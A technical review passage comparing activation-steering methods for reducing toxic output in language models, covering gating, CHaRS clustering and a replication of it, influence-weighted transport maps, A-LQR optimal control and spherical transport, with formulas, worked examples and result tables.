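The gate's misses matter most just before a toxic word, when the text so far may still look harmless. The closest evidence comes from a test on 2,000 online posts in which people had marked the toxic passages. Within toxic posts, the gate's value was higher on a random toxic token than on a random harmless one 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The gate can therefore partly locate toxicity in finished text, but the test doesn't show how early it reacts. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Right Token, Right Time* that a gate based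 only on the current activation cannot distinguish a brief lapse from a lasting drift, and may stop steering too early. Their alternative adds a running average over recent tokens. When all the gates compared were limited to steering the same small share of tokens, theirs changed behaviour most. They tested it with fixed vectors, not transport maps.

Neither RADIANT's nor DSAS's developers report how often their classifiers flag harmless text that quotes an insult or mentions a religious or ethnic group. There are two reasons to expect such errors. The toxicity labels in RealToxicityPrompts come from Perspective, so a gate can inherit that classifier's biases. And in a sample of 32 sentences, a word can easily appear more often on the toxic side by chance. If eight toxic sentences and only one control sentence mentioned Muslims, the gate could learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of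 toxicity. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues showed that DSAS reverts to roughly half-strength steering when random noise swamps its training data, but this wouldn't protect against a biased sample, which would make the gate misclassify harmless text with high confidence.

Evidence from refusal steering suggests that detection can keep such errors low. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used XSTest, a set of questions that includes many safe ones with alarming wording. The unsteered model refused 21.6% of the safe questions. Constant steering raised this to 45.6%, but steering only after a classifier had judged a prompt unsafe raised it only to 22.0%. On another test set, the model refused 85.9% of unsafe prompts with this conditional steering, down from 96.0% with constant steering but well above the 58.3% without steering.

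A developer using DSAS could try to reduce false alarms by adding harmless sentences to the control set that quote insults or discuss the groups that insults target. The researchers did something similar when steering a model away from bananas. They paired sentences about bananas with control sentences that had the same structure but different topics, so that the gate would respond to bananas and not to the phrasing. They have not reported a comparable test for toxicity.

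## Several clusters per class: CHaRS and a later test of it

A gate changes how far an activation moves, but under the mean shift every activation still moves in the same direction. Toxic comments include insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity groups, and one direction may not suit all of them. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (CHaRS), by Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), therefore splits each class into clusters and moves each activation according to the clusters nearest to it. Illia Makarov's *One Vector or Many?* (October 2026) tested how much clustering adds to the mean shift.

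### Why one map may not fit every kind of toxicity

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a cloud of source activations that lies between two groups of target activations. The mean shift moves the whole cloud into the gap between the groups, where the model produces neither kind of target text, and changing the strength of the shift does not fix this.

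An affine map has more freedom, but it always sends the midpoint of two activations to the midpoint of their destinations. If obscene comments lay midway between insults and threats, the map would have to place them midway between the destinations of the other two. In thousands of dimensions, three group centres seldom lie on one line, so some affine map could usually match them all. But the methods described so far do not fit such a map, because the mean-and-covariance map uses only the overall mean and covariance of each class, and Linear-AcT treats each coordinate separately.

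Whether toxic activations form separate groups is uncertain. Abdullaev and colleagues base their case for clusters on harmful instructions given to chat models. They applied k-means, a standard procedure that divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters, to the last-token activations of Gemma 2 9B. One cluster contained mostly requests for malware, and another contained mostly requests about violence and terrorism. But k-means divides any set of points into as many clusters as the user asks for, so its output doesn't show that the groups are separate, and results for harmful instructions may not hold for toxic comments.

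Findings on toxic text are mixed. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) reports that the five most toxic directions in a model, taken from different layers, are almost parallel. However, it ranked directions using a list of bad words, which favours those associated with swearing. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) reports that only some toxic directions in GPT-2 resemble one another across layers.

### How CHaRS builds its map

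The theory behind CHaRS treats each class as a mixture of Gaussian clouds. Transport between two mixtures has two levels. A plan sets how much of each toxic cloud goes to each non-toxic cloud, and the Gaussian formula determines how points move within each pair. Abdullaev and colleagues simplify the second level by assuming that paired clouds have the same covariance, which leaves only a translation for each pair.

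Another variant gave each cloud its own variance in every coordinate. The task was to make Qwen 2.5 7B comply with harmful requests. With five clusters, this lowered the success rate from 95.2% to 86.5%. With one cluster, the rate was 85.6%, compared with 91.3% for the mean shift. Poorly estimated variances may explain the lower rates.

The practical procedure has four steps:

1. k-means divides the toxic activations into K clusters with centres sᵢ, and the non-toxic activations into K clusters with centres tⱼ. The size pᵢ is the share of toxic activations in cluster i.
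2. The Sinkhorn algorithm computes an entropic transport plan between the clusters, with the squared distances between centres as costs. The entry Pᵢⱼ is the share of all toxic activations that goes from toxic cluster i to non-toxic cluster j.
3. Each toxic cluster gets a displacement from its own centre to the weighted average of its destinations: vᵢ = (Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ tⱼ)/pᵢ − sᵢ.
4. While the model writes, each activation a moves by a mixture of these displacements:

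a′ = a + λ Σᵢ wᵢ(a) vᵢ, with wᵢ(a) proportional to pᵢ exp(−|a − sᵢ|²/(σh)).

The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and favour nearby clusters. The bandwidth σ controls how strongly they do so, and a small σ gives almost all the weight to the nearest clusters. The scale h is the median squared distance from a to the toxic centres. The formula follows the released code, which scales the distances differently from the published formula.

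Suppose three quarters of the toxic activations are insults centred at (0, 0), and the rest are threats centred at (4, 0). Three quarters of the non-toxic activations are centred at (0, 3), and the rest at (6, 0). The squared distances from the insult centre to the two non-toxic centres are 9 and 36, and those from the threat centre are 25 and 4. Exact transport therefore sends all the insults to (0, 3) and all the threats to (6, 0), with displacements of (0, 3) and (2, 0).

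The mean shift adds (0.5, 2.25) to every activation. It moves the centre of the threats to (4.5, 2.25), which is 2.7 from their destination. The centre started 2 away, so the mean shift moves it farther from the destination.

The next table shows the displacements under CHaRS with σ = 1. With an even number of clusters, the code uses the lower of the two middle values as the median, so h here is the smaller squared distance.

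| Activation | Weight of insults | Weight of threats | Displacement at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | (0, 3) |
| (2, 0) | 0.75 | 0.25 | (0.5, 2.25) |
| (2.5, 0) | 0.34 | 0.66 | (1.33, 1.01) |
| (3.5, 0) | 0.00 | 1.00 | (2, 0) |

An activation near a cluster's centre moves almost exactly as that cluster does. An activation halfway between the two centres is equally close to both, so the weights equal the cluster sizes and the displacement equals the mean shift.

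Entropic regularisation splits each cluster between targets. If ε equals the median cost, 17 here, about 11% of the insults go to (6, 0) and 33% of the threats go to (0, 3). The displacements become (0.65, 2.67) for insults and (0.04, 0.98) for threats, so the threats now move mostly upwards instead of to the right.

With a single cluster per class, the centres are the two class means and the only weight is 1. Every activation then moves by λ(mₜ − mₛ), which is the mean shift.

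### CHaRS-PCT

CHaRS with principal component thresholding (CHaRS-PCT) removes some of the variation between displacements. It first averages the vectors tⱼ − sᵢ over all pairs of clusters, weighted by the plan, to get the mean shift. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which the vectors vary most around this mean, and CHaRS-PCT keeps only the first few.

K clusters per class give at most 2K − 2 such directions, because each of the two classes has K centres, which vary around their average in at most K − 1 directions. Four clusters per class therefore give at most six directions, however many coordinates the activations have.

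With exact transport in the example above, the displacements (0, 3) and (2, 0) differ from the mean shift only along the direction (2, −3). CHaRS-PCT is identical to CHaRS if it keeps this direction, and only the mean shift is left if the direction is dropped. In general, CHaRS-PCT lies between CHaRS and the mean shift. Abdullaev and colleagues suggest that dropping the weaker directions reduces the noise that builds up when maps act on many layers.

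### The comparison with Linear-AcT

For the toxicity test, Abdullaev and colleagues fitted their maps layer by layer, as in Linear-AcT. They used 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and the same classifier, model judge and quality measures as Rodríguez and colleagues.

| | Flagged by classifier | Flagged by judge | Wikipedia perplexity | Generation perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
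| **Gemma 2 2B** | 2.93% | 10.77% | 14.40 | 6.24 | 53.0% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 4.60% | 14.62 | 6.27 | 51.8% |
| CHaRS | 0.53% | 3.63% | 15.06 | 6.25 | 50.7% |
| CHaRS-PCT | 0.57% | 3.47% | 15.17 | 6.45 | 50.2% |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 4.80% | 14.60% | 9.17 | 5.86 | 65.5% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 7.73% | 9.32 | 5.62 | 64.6% |
| CHaRS | 1.23% | 4.80% | 9.85 | 5.68 | 64.5% |
| CHaRS-PCT | 1.17% | 4.47% | 9.79 | 5.56 | 64.4% |
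| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 3.43% | 10.27% | 10.13 | 6.64 | 74.3% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 6.10% | 10.36 | 6.54 | 73.7% |
| CHaRS | 1.03% | 4.97% | 10.61 | 6.42 | 73.4% |
| CHaRS-PCT | 1.07% | 4.37% | 10.51 | 6.46 | 73.3% |

Both versions of CHaRS left less toxicity than Linear-AcT on all three models. The largest reductions relative to Linear-AcT were 43% as measured by the classifier (CHaRS on Qwen) and 42% as measured by the judge (CHaRS-PCT on Llama). The reported averages and standard deviations are consistent with three runs of 1,000 texts each. If those were the sample sizes, the classifier flagged about 54 texts with Linear-AcT and 31 with CHaRS on Qwen, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. On Gemma the counts would be about 20 and 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

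CHaRS and CHaRS-PCT both harmed general performance more than Linear-AcT on some measures, although the researchers write that neither does harm relative to Linear-AcT or the unsteered model. CHaRS raised Wikipedia perplexity by 0.66 on Gemma, 0.68 on Llama and 0.48 on Qwen, while Linear-AcT raised it by 0.22, 0.15 and 0.23. On Gemma, MMLU accuracy fell by 2.3 points with CHaRS and 2.8 with CHaRS-PCT, compared with 1.3 for Linear-AcT. Some of the lower toxicity may therefore come simply from changing the activations more.

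The comparison also omits the mean shift, which is the same as CHaRS with one cluster. In the experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues, the mean shift did as well as Linear-AcT on Gemma and Llama, so outperforming Linear-AcT does not show whether several clusters are better than one.

### Why CHaRS can behave like the mean shift

Makarov proves that the displacements always average to the mean shift when each counts in proportion to the size of its cluster:

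Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ = mₜ − mₛ.

Every transport plan empties each toxic cluster and fills each non-toxic cluster, so its average displacement is the shift from the toxic mean to the non-toxic mean. In the example, exact transport gives 0.75 × (0, 3) + 0.25 × (2, 0) = (0.5, 2.25). The blurred plan gives the same average from different displacements. CHaRS can therefore differ from the mean shift only for activations whose weights wᵢ differ from the cluster sizes.

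In the released code they hardly differ. The code groups the average activations of whole comments into four clusters and sets σ to 1. The four centres lie close together, while a single token lies far from all of them, at nearly the same distance from each. Suppose an activation sits exactly at the centre of the threats in the two coordinates of the example, but other coordinates add 100 to both squared distances. The squared distance is then 100 to the centre of the threats and 116 to the other centre, and the weight of the threats is only 0.28, close to their share of 0.25. The displacement is (0.56, 2.16), almost the mean shift, even though the activation matches the threats exactly in the coordinates that distinguish the clusters.

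Makarov found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B and in IBM's Granite 3.1 2B. With the settings in the code, the average displacement differed from the mean shift by 0.7% to 2.7% of its length. The two methods also produced similar text. When each steered only the middle layer at strength 2, their continuations were identical for 54% of prompts on Gemma and 46% on Granite.

Makarov then compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT, steering every layer with the CHaRS researchers' code. Before the run, Makarov decided to count the methods as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference stayed within 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. All eight tests (two models, two measures and two strengths) met this standard. CHaRS showed no advantage over Linear-AcT either.

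These results do not refute the published ones directly. Makarov did not test Llama 3 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B, where CHaRS had its clearest advantage, and used a different classifier. The programs also picked the most probable next token every time instead of sampling. On Gemma, steering every layer raised the model's perplexity on human-written text 3 to 17 times as much as published experiments found on Wikipedia, so the set-ups may differ in other ways too.

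### A map with 32 clusters

The identity also suggests how to build a map that does differ from the mean shift. Makarov clustered single tokens instead of whole comments, used 32 clusters per class and reduced σ to 0.1. Makarov also set ε to a hundredth of the median cost, so that each toxic cluster was paired mainly with a few non-toxic ones. Each map used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and acted on the residual stream at the middle layer.

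The main test used 3,000 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity is the average probability of being toxic that toxic-bert, a public classifier, assigns to the texts, not the share of texts it flags. The table shows the results at strength 3, including those for a nearly constant map, described below, that Makarov built from the same clusters and plan.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Granite 3.1 2B |
|---|---|---|
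| Unsteered | 0.167 | 0.213 |
| Mean shift | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Nearly constant map | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| 32-cluster map | 0.015 | 0.020 |

The mean shift removes 85% of the toxicity on Gemma and 76% on Granite. The 32-cluster map leaves 39% less toxicity than the mean shift on Gemma and 61% less on Granite. When Makarov repeated the clustering from other random starting points, this further reduction ranged from 37% to 39% on Gemma and from 51% to 61% on Granite. The number of continuations that scored at least 0.5 fell from 50 to 26 on Gemma and from 128 to 30 on Granite.

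The 32-cluster map's advantage over the mean shift depends on strong steering. At strength 2, the map leaves 16% and 29% less toxicity. At strength 1, where the toxic distribution should reach the non-toxic one according to transport theory, the differences are 4% and 6%, and neither is statistically significant. So the theory does not explain why the map works better at strength 3, where activations move three times as far as full transport requires.

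### The nearly constant map

The control map gives almost every token the same displacement. Makarov set σ to 10, so that nearness hardly matters, and left the cluster sizes out of the weights. The 32 displacements therefore count about equally. In the two-cluster example, this displacement would be the plain average of (0, 3) and (2, 0), which is (1, 1.5), whereas the mean shift is (0.5, 2.25).

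This single vector leaves 30% less toxicity than the mean shift on Gemma and 29% less on Granite. On Gemma, the 32-cluster map does not differ significantly from the single vector. On Granite, it is clearly better, removing a further 32% of the toxicity that the mean shift leaves. Treating tokens differently may help on Granite, but the two maps differ both in σ and in the use of cluster sizes, so the experiment does not show which difference produced the gain.

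The control works partly because it moves activations 4% to 10% farther along the mean shift, and in a slightly different direction overall. A lucky random starting point for k-means may also have helped. When Makarov left cluster sizes out of similar maps, changing the starting point changed the average displacement by 12% to 29% of its length.

The contents of the clusters also fit poorly with the original argument. Most of the largest toxic clusters contain function words and other frequent words, while those with the longest displacements contain profanity, slurs and strings of repeated characters. The clusters group tokens mainly by their role in the text and do not separate insults from threats. Along the direction of the mean shift, the map moves words typical of toxic comments only 1% to 6% farther than the mean shift does, and it moves function words and punctuation 11% to 17% less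 far.

### Text quality

At strength 3, even the mean shift raises median generation perplexity, measured with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, by 33% on Gemma and 36% on Granite. The 32-cluster map raises it further, and on Granite its median perplexity is 17% higher than the mean shift's.

At equal toxicity, however, the 32-cluster map has lower perplexity than the mean shift, by 7.2% on Gemma and 12.5% on Granite. The mean shift needs a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to match the toxicity of the 32-cluster map at strength 3. The nearly constant map's perplexity is only 2.0% and 7.5% lower than the mean shift's in the same comparison.

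These maps also degrade the model on harmless text, because they act on every token. On 3,000 prompts that were not toxic, the mean shift at strength 3 raised perplexity by 23% on Gemma and 28% on Granite, and the 32-cluster map raised it by 25% and 37%. Makarov did not combine the maps with a gate.

The sharp pairing was essential. With ε at the median cost, as in the CHaRS code, the 32-cluster map badly degraded the text at strength 3. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell to 0.53 on Gemma and 0.63 on Granite, compared with about 0.9 under the mean shift. Generation perplexity did not reflect the damage, and on Gemma it even fell from 7.0 at strength 2 to 6.5 at strength 3.

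The two-cluster example suggests why blurring is harmful. As ε grows, both toxic clusters move toward the overall non-toxic mean, (1.5, 2.25). The threats at (4, 0) then move by (−2.5, 2.25), away from the nearby non-toxic cluster at (6, 0). With a small σ, each activation moves by nearly the full displacement of its own cluster, and a strength of 3 triples that displacement. Makarov proposes a similar explanation but did not test it.

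### Disagreement between classifiers

toxic-bert learned from the same collection of comments that Makarov used to fit the maps, so the maps may remove exactly what this classifier detects. Makarov therefore scored the outputs with two classifiers trained on other data, one on offensive tweets and one on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech that often contains no swear words. The table gives the score under the 32-cluster map relative to the score under the mean shift.

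| | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic-bert | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
| Offensive tweets | −3% | −9% | −7% | −18% |
| ToxiGen | −12% | −21% | −28% | −56% |

All the differences on Granite are statistically significant. On Gemma, the offensive-language classifier confirms the advantage only at strength 3, and the ToxiGen classifier does not confirm it at either strength. Makarov concludes that the gain on Gemma may come largely from reducing profanity and slurs, which would fit the contents of the clusters with the longest displacements. When toxicity is measured with JEV, a commercial model, the 32-cluster map's perplexity advantage at equal toxicity is about half as large.

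### Models with 8-bit and 4-bit weights

Developers often compress a model's weights from 16 bits each to 8 or 4 to save memory. This quantization slightly changes the activations, so a map fitted to the original model might no longer suit the compressed one. Makarov tested two common formats, the 8-bit INT8 and the 4-bit NF4. INT8 moved a comment's average activation by 2% to 3% of the activation's length, and NF4 moved it by 7% to 11%.

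Without steering, NF4 raised toxicity by 12% on Granite and 8% on Gemma, although the Gemma increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. INT8 had no significant effect. Steering still worked in both formats. At strength 3, the 32-cluster map removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity of the unsteered model with the same weights. The next table gives toxicity under this map relative to the mean shift in each format.

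| | Gemma 2 2B | Granite 3.1 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | −39% | −61% |
| 8-bit, map from the 16-bit model | −29% | −60% |
| 4-bit, map from the 16-bit model | −46% | −56% |
| 4-bit, map fitted again | −36% | −57% |

Refitting the 32-cluster map on the 4-bit model did not significantly reduce toxicity compared with reusing the old map. The confidence intervals allow for some extra toxicity from reuse, but at most 14% of the toxicity that remains after the mean shift. Developers can therefore probably fit a map once and reuse it after compression, at least on models of this size.

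### What remains of the argument for clusters

Makarov's results give little support to CHaRS with the settings in its released code, at least on the two small models tested. Using clusters can still reduce toxicity further when the map works on single tokens. The study does not establish that optimal transport is the reason, because Makarov did not try pairing each toxic cluster with its nearest non-toxic one, or replacing the 32-cluster map with a single vector equal to its average displacement.

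Abdullaev and colleagues compared ways of pairing clusters, but on harmful requests rather than toxic text. When each method used its best number of clusters, optimal transport succeeded on 95.2% of 104 requests and nearest-neighbour pairing on 94.2%, a difference of one request. The gap was much larger with five clusters, at 95.2% against 76.9%, but five was the best number for optimal transport and not for nearest-neighbour pairing.

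Clusters have also helped without a transport plan. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) clusters the outputs of each attention head and pairs the clusters so that the vectors between them are as nearly parallel as possible. When the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B was given prompts from TET, a language model judged 74.0% of its responses safe without steering, 77.3% with a mean shift at one layer and 79.1% with ITI. Moving each activation along the vector of its nearest cluster raised the share to 84.7%. Using the vector most closely aligned with the activation instead gave 78.9%, no better than ITI.

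The highest share in that comparison, 91.7%, came from a single fixed vector. Wang and colleagues took it from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into many separate features. Like Makarov's nearly constant map, this result suggests that the mean shift may fall short because of the direction it uses, not because it uses only one.

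## Changing what counts as a small change

Optimal transport minimizes how far activations move, measured by squared distance. Developers care more about how much the model's text changes. The two can differ widely, because next-token probabilities depend far more on some directions in activation space than on others.

### Equal distances, unequal effects

Suppose the last activation before the output layer has two coordinates, a₁ and a₂, and only two next tokens are possible. The output layer gives "friend" the score a₁ + a₂ and "idiot" the score −a₁ + a₂. When a₁ = 0, each token has a 50% probability. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the score of "friend" by 1 and lowers that of "idiot" by 1, so the probability of "idiot" falls to 12%. Adding (0, 1) raises both scores by 1 and leaves the probabilities at 50%. Both shifts have length 1, so optimal transport penalizes them equally.

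The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new token probabilities captures the difference. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for small shifts, this divergence is about half the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its probability. The shift (0, 1) changes every score equally, so the variance is zero. For (1, 0), the variance is 1 and the formula gives 0.5. The true divergence is 0.33; the formula is inaccurate here because the shift is not small. The effect of a direction also depends on the text so far. If "friend" already had a probability of 99%, the variance for the same shift would be only 0.04.

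A shift in an earlier layer passes through the remaining layers first. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, approximate its effect on the output as

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

Here δ is the shift, the Jacobian J describes how small changes at the steered layer alter the last activation, and H describes how sensitive the token probabilities are to that activation. Squared distance would be the right measure if G were a multiple of the identity matrix, but in GPT-2 Small its eigenvalues fell by a factor of more than a million within the first few hundred of 768 directions.

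The researchers then derived the shift that changes a chosen concept with the smallest predicted KL divergence. They tested it on verb endings, such as turning "run" into "runs", not on toxicity. Replacing G with the identity matrix increased the unwanted change in other tokens' probabilities by a median of 30% on GPT-2 Small, 79% on Llama 3 8B and 145% on Qwen 3 8B. In the deepest layers tested on the two larger models, the difference was no longer significant.

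Using δᵀGδ as the transport cost would not change every map. With a fixed G, the mean shift remains optimal between two clouds that differ only in position, for the same reason as with squared distance. Coordinate-wise maps also stay the same if G merely gives each coordinate a different weight. The full Gaussian map does change. In the earlier example, where the correlation had to go from +0.8 to −0.8, the ordinary map sends (1, 1) to (1/3, 1/3). If the first coordinate affected the output far more than the second, the cheapest map would approach

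T(a₁, a₂) = (a₁, a₂ − 1.6a₁),

which sends (1, 1) to (1, −0.6) and leaves the first coordinate alone. The three methods below, which researchers have tested on toxicity, do not use G as the transport cost. They change other parts of the problem.

### Weighting comments by their influence

*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) keeps the straight-line transport maps of Linear-AcT and LinEAS but changes how training comments are weighted. Earlier methods give a violent threat and a borderline remark the same weight. This method gives more weight to comments that would do the most to make the model toxic if it were trained on them.

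The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes neutral sentence openings, each with a toxic and a harmless completion. For each opening, the program computes how changes in the model's weights would raise the probability of the toxic completion relative to the harmless one. It scales these gradients to length 1 and averages them into a vector q.
2. For each toxic comment, the program computes the gradient g of the model's prediction loss. The comment's influence is −qᵀ(C + ηI)⁻¹g, where C measures how strongly changes in the weights alter predictions on 100 Wikipedia extracts, and η is a small positive constant.
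3. Within each layer, the program standardises the influence scores and gives each comment a weight proportional to exp(score/τ). A large τ makes the weights nearly equal, and a small τ puts almost all the weight on one comment.
4. It fits the transport maps to the weighted comments.

The matrix C is the "curvature" in the paper's subtitle. Suppose the model has two weights and q = (1, 1). A training step on comment A would change the weights by (2, 0), and a step on comment B by (0, 1). Without C, their influence scores are 2 and 1. If the first weight strongly affects predictions on Wikipedia, so that C has entries 9 and 0 on its diagonal, then with η = 1 the scores become 0.2 and 1. Comment B now counts more because learning from it would increase the model's toxicity with less change to its other behaviour.

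C has the same form as G in *FishBack*, but it concerns changes to the model's weights rather than its activations. It affects only the importance of each comment, and the transport still treats all directions in activation space alike. Changes of equal distance can therefore still have different effects on the text. To make the computation feasible, Dixon and colleagues use only the weights of the MLP steps and treat each weight matrix separately. Each comment gets its own score in each layer, and for toxicity the influence is concentrated in the middle layers.

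The maps still match percentiles, but each toxic comment now takes up a share of the percentile scale equal to its weight. In the earlier example, the toxic activations were 1 and 3 and the non-toxic ones were 0 and 2. If the toxic ones have weights of 1/4 and 3/4, the activation of 1 covers the first quarter of the scale and is matched to 0. The activation of 3 covers the rest, with the next quarter matched to 0 and the remaining half to 2. The best-fitting line has slope 2/3 and constant −2/3, so it maps 1 to 0 and 3 to about 1.33. With equal weights, the line would map 3 to 2.

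Weighting can make the steering stronger. If the most influential comments also have the most extreme activations, the maps move activations farther, which alone could lower toxicity. Weighting also makes the maps noisier. In a test on 1,000 comments, the weights in the middle layers were so uneven that the weighted sample was equivalent to only 10 to 100 comments.

The main experiment used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and applied all maps at full strength. The table gives the share of outputs that the RoBERTa classifier flagged. The table's Wikipedia perplexities are on a different scale from those in the Apple papers.

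| | Flagged, RealToxicityPrompts | Flagged, TET | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B** | 3.3% | 13.3% | 32.30 | 55.0% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.5% | 4.8% | 32.43 | 52.4% |
| Weighted Linear-AcT | 0.3% | 1.8% | 51.60 | 43.8% |
| LinEAS | 0.6% | 3.6% | 32.44 | 52.0% |
| Weighted LinEAS | 0.8% | 3.3% | 34.57 | 52.0% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 3.6% | 23.2% | 24.20 | 56.2% |
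| Linear-AcT | 1.9% | 16.6% | 26.07 | 51.7% |
| Weighted Linear-AcT | 1.4% | 15.9% | 34.74 | 27.6% |
| LinEAS | 1.2% | 12.0% | 25.51 | 55.4% |
| Weighted LinEAS | 0.7% | 11.2% | 25.06 | 55.4% |

Most of the gains from weighting are small. Assuming 1,000 prompts per test set, Llama produced 7 flagged texts on RealToxicityPrompts with weighted LinEAS and 12 with plain LinEAS, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The one large gain was for weighted Linear-AcT on TET with Gemma, but perplexity was 59% higher and MMLU accuracy 8.6 points lower than with the unweighted version. On Llama, weighted Linear-AcT reduced MMLU accuracy almost to the level of guessing, and toxicity was barely lower than with the unweighted version.

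A separate test on 500 generated texts is more favourable to weighting. The average probability of toxicity, according to a Llama 3 8B judge, was 0.095 with LinEAS and 0.018 with weighted LinEAS on Gemma, and 0.101 and 0.052 on Llama. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The damage to the model was about the same with and without weights, apart from slightly higher perplexity on Gemma.

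Leaving the first and last layers unsteered undid most of the damage that weighted Linear-AcT did to Llama, raising MMLU accuracy to 52.4%. But the classifier flagged 19.6% of Llama's outputs on TET in this setup, slightly more than the 19.1% it flagged with unweighted maps in the same layers.

The comparison omits the mean shift and does not isolate the role of curvature. Dixon and colleagues found that influence ranks comments differently from a score that uses only activations and takes less compute, with a rank correlation of 0.32. They leave comparing influence with other ways of weighting the comments to future work.

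### Steering as an optimal-control problem

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* accounts for how later layers transform a correction. Its method, A-LQR, adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool in control engineering. A-LQR shares with optimal transport only the aim of bringing activations to a non-toxic target with small changes, and it does not compute a transport map.

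Let δₖ be the difference between the last token's activation at layer k and its target, and uₖ the correction that the program adds to the layer's output. For small differences, a layer acts approximately like a matrix:

δₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖδₖ + uₖ.

Aₖ is the layer's Jacobian, computed at the average non-toxic activation. The regulator chooses the corrections that minimise

Σₖ (δₖᵀQδₖ + uₖᵀRuₖ) + a similar penalty on the final difference.

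Q sets the penalty for missing the target, and R sets the penalty for large corrections. Working backwards from the last layer gives a matrix Kₖ for each layer, and the best correction is uₖ = −Kₖδₖ.

Suppose an activation has one coordinate and starts 1 above its target. The first layer leaves this difference unchanged and the second doubles it, so without steering the final difference is 2. We want to minimize the sum of the squares of the final difference and the two corrections. If we correct only after the second layer, the best correction is −1, which leaves a difference of 1 and gives a sum of 2. If we correct after both layers, the best corrections are −2/3 after the first and −1/3 after the second, which leave a difference of 1/3 and give a sum of 2/3. The early correction is larger because the second layer doubles its effect.

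This calculation accounts for how the layers affect a correction, but not for how the correction affects token probabilities. The R term still penalises corrections by their size, so two corrections of equal size can receive the same penalty even if one changes the text much more.

Computing new Jacobians for every token would be too slow, so the program computes the matrices Kₖ once and reuses them. This works only if a layer's Jacobian is similar across texts. In Gemma 2 2B, the similarity between Jacobians from unrelated texts, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, so the approximation is rougher there.

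A-LQR measures the difference from the target along a single direction. If v is the mean-shift direction scaled to length 1, and μ is the length of the mean shift, the correction is

uₖ = (λμ − v · zₖ) Kₖv,

where zₖ is the current activation. Kₖv is a fixed vector, so A-LQR always pushes a given layer's activations along the same line. Only the size of the push depends on the activation, and it reverses if the activation is already past the target.

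The target λμ is not always the non-toxic mean. If the toxic and non-toxic means lie at 0 and 2 along v, then μ is 2, and λ = 1 puts the target at the non-toxic mean. If they lie at 4 and 6, μ is still 2, so λ = 1 puts the target at 2, below both means. The strength λ therefore does not have the fixed meaning it has for transport maps, and it has to be tuned.

The table shows the share of flagged outputs on RealToxicityPrompts, followed by generation perplexity. Setpoint-PID is a simpler controller that has the same target but doesn't use Jacobians. It sets each correction from the current error, the accumulated past errors and the latest change in the error.

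| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.16% (8.95) | 5.14% (6.74) | 3.26% (8.30) |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50% (8.70) | 0.72% (7.92) | 3.64% (10.03) |
| Linear-AcT | 0.92% (8.77) | 1.04% (7.46) | 0.78% (8.94) |
| Setpoint-PID | 0.80% (11.68) | 0.66% (8.10) | 0.60% (8.17) |
| A-LQR | 0.18% (12.26) | 0.12% (8.35) | 0.12% (9.01) |

A-LQR left the least toxicity on all three models and changed MMLU accuracy by only about one point. On Qwen 14B, about 6 in 5,000 texts were still flagged as toxic with A-LQR, compared with 39 with Linear-AcT at almost the same perplexity, which is good evidence of an advantage. The comparison on Gemma is less fair because A-LQR raised perplexity by 37%, while both AcT methods slightly lowered it and so might have tolerated stronger steering. On the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B, A-LQR reduced the flagged share from 3.40% to 0.12%, but perplexity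 rose from 8.96 to 22.35.

A further test on highly toxic prompts compared the two controllers at several strengths. Setpoint-PID usually removed more toxicity at the same λ, but its text became incoherent on most models at high strengths. A-LQR produced more varied word pairs at similar levels of toxicity on four of the six models, while Setpoint-PID did so on the two Gemma models. Modelling the layers therefore seems to help on most models, but not all.

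A-LQR also slows generation. On Llama 3 8B, speed fell from 47 to 34 tokens per second, and the matrices Kₖ took up 2 GB. The formula needs only the vectors v and Kₖv for each layer, so an implementation could avoid most of that storage.

### Transport on a sphere

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) changes the geometry of the space instead. The lengths of activations at a given layer vary little, with standard deviations of 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean in the four models tested, so the paper's method, COBRAS, treats activations as points on a sphere and changes only their direction. For example, the midpoint of the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, while the midpoint of the arc between them is (0.71, 0.71), which still has length 1.

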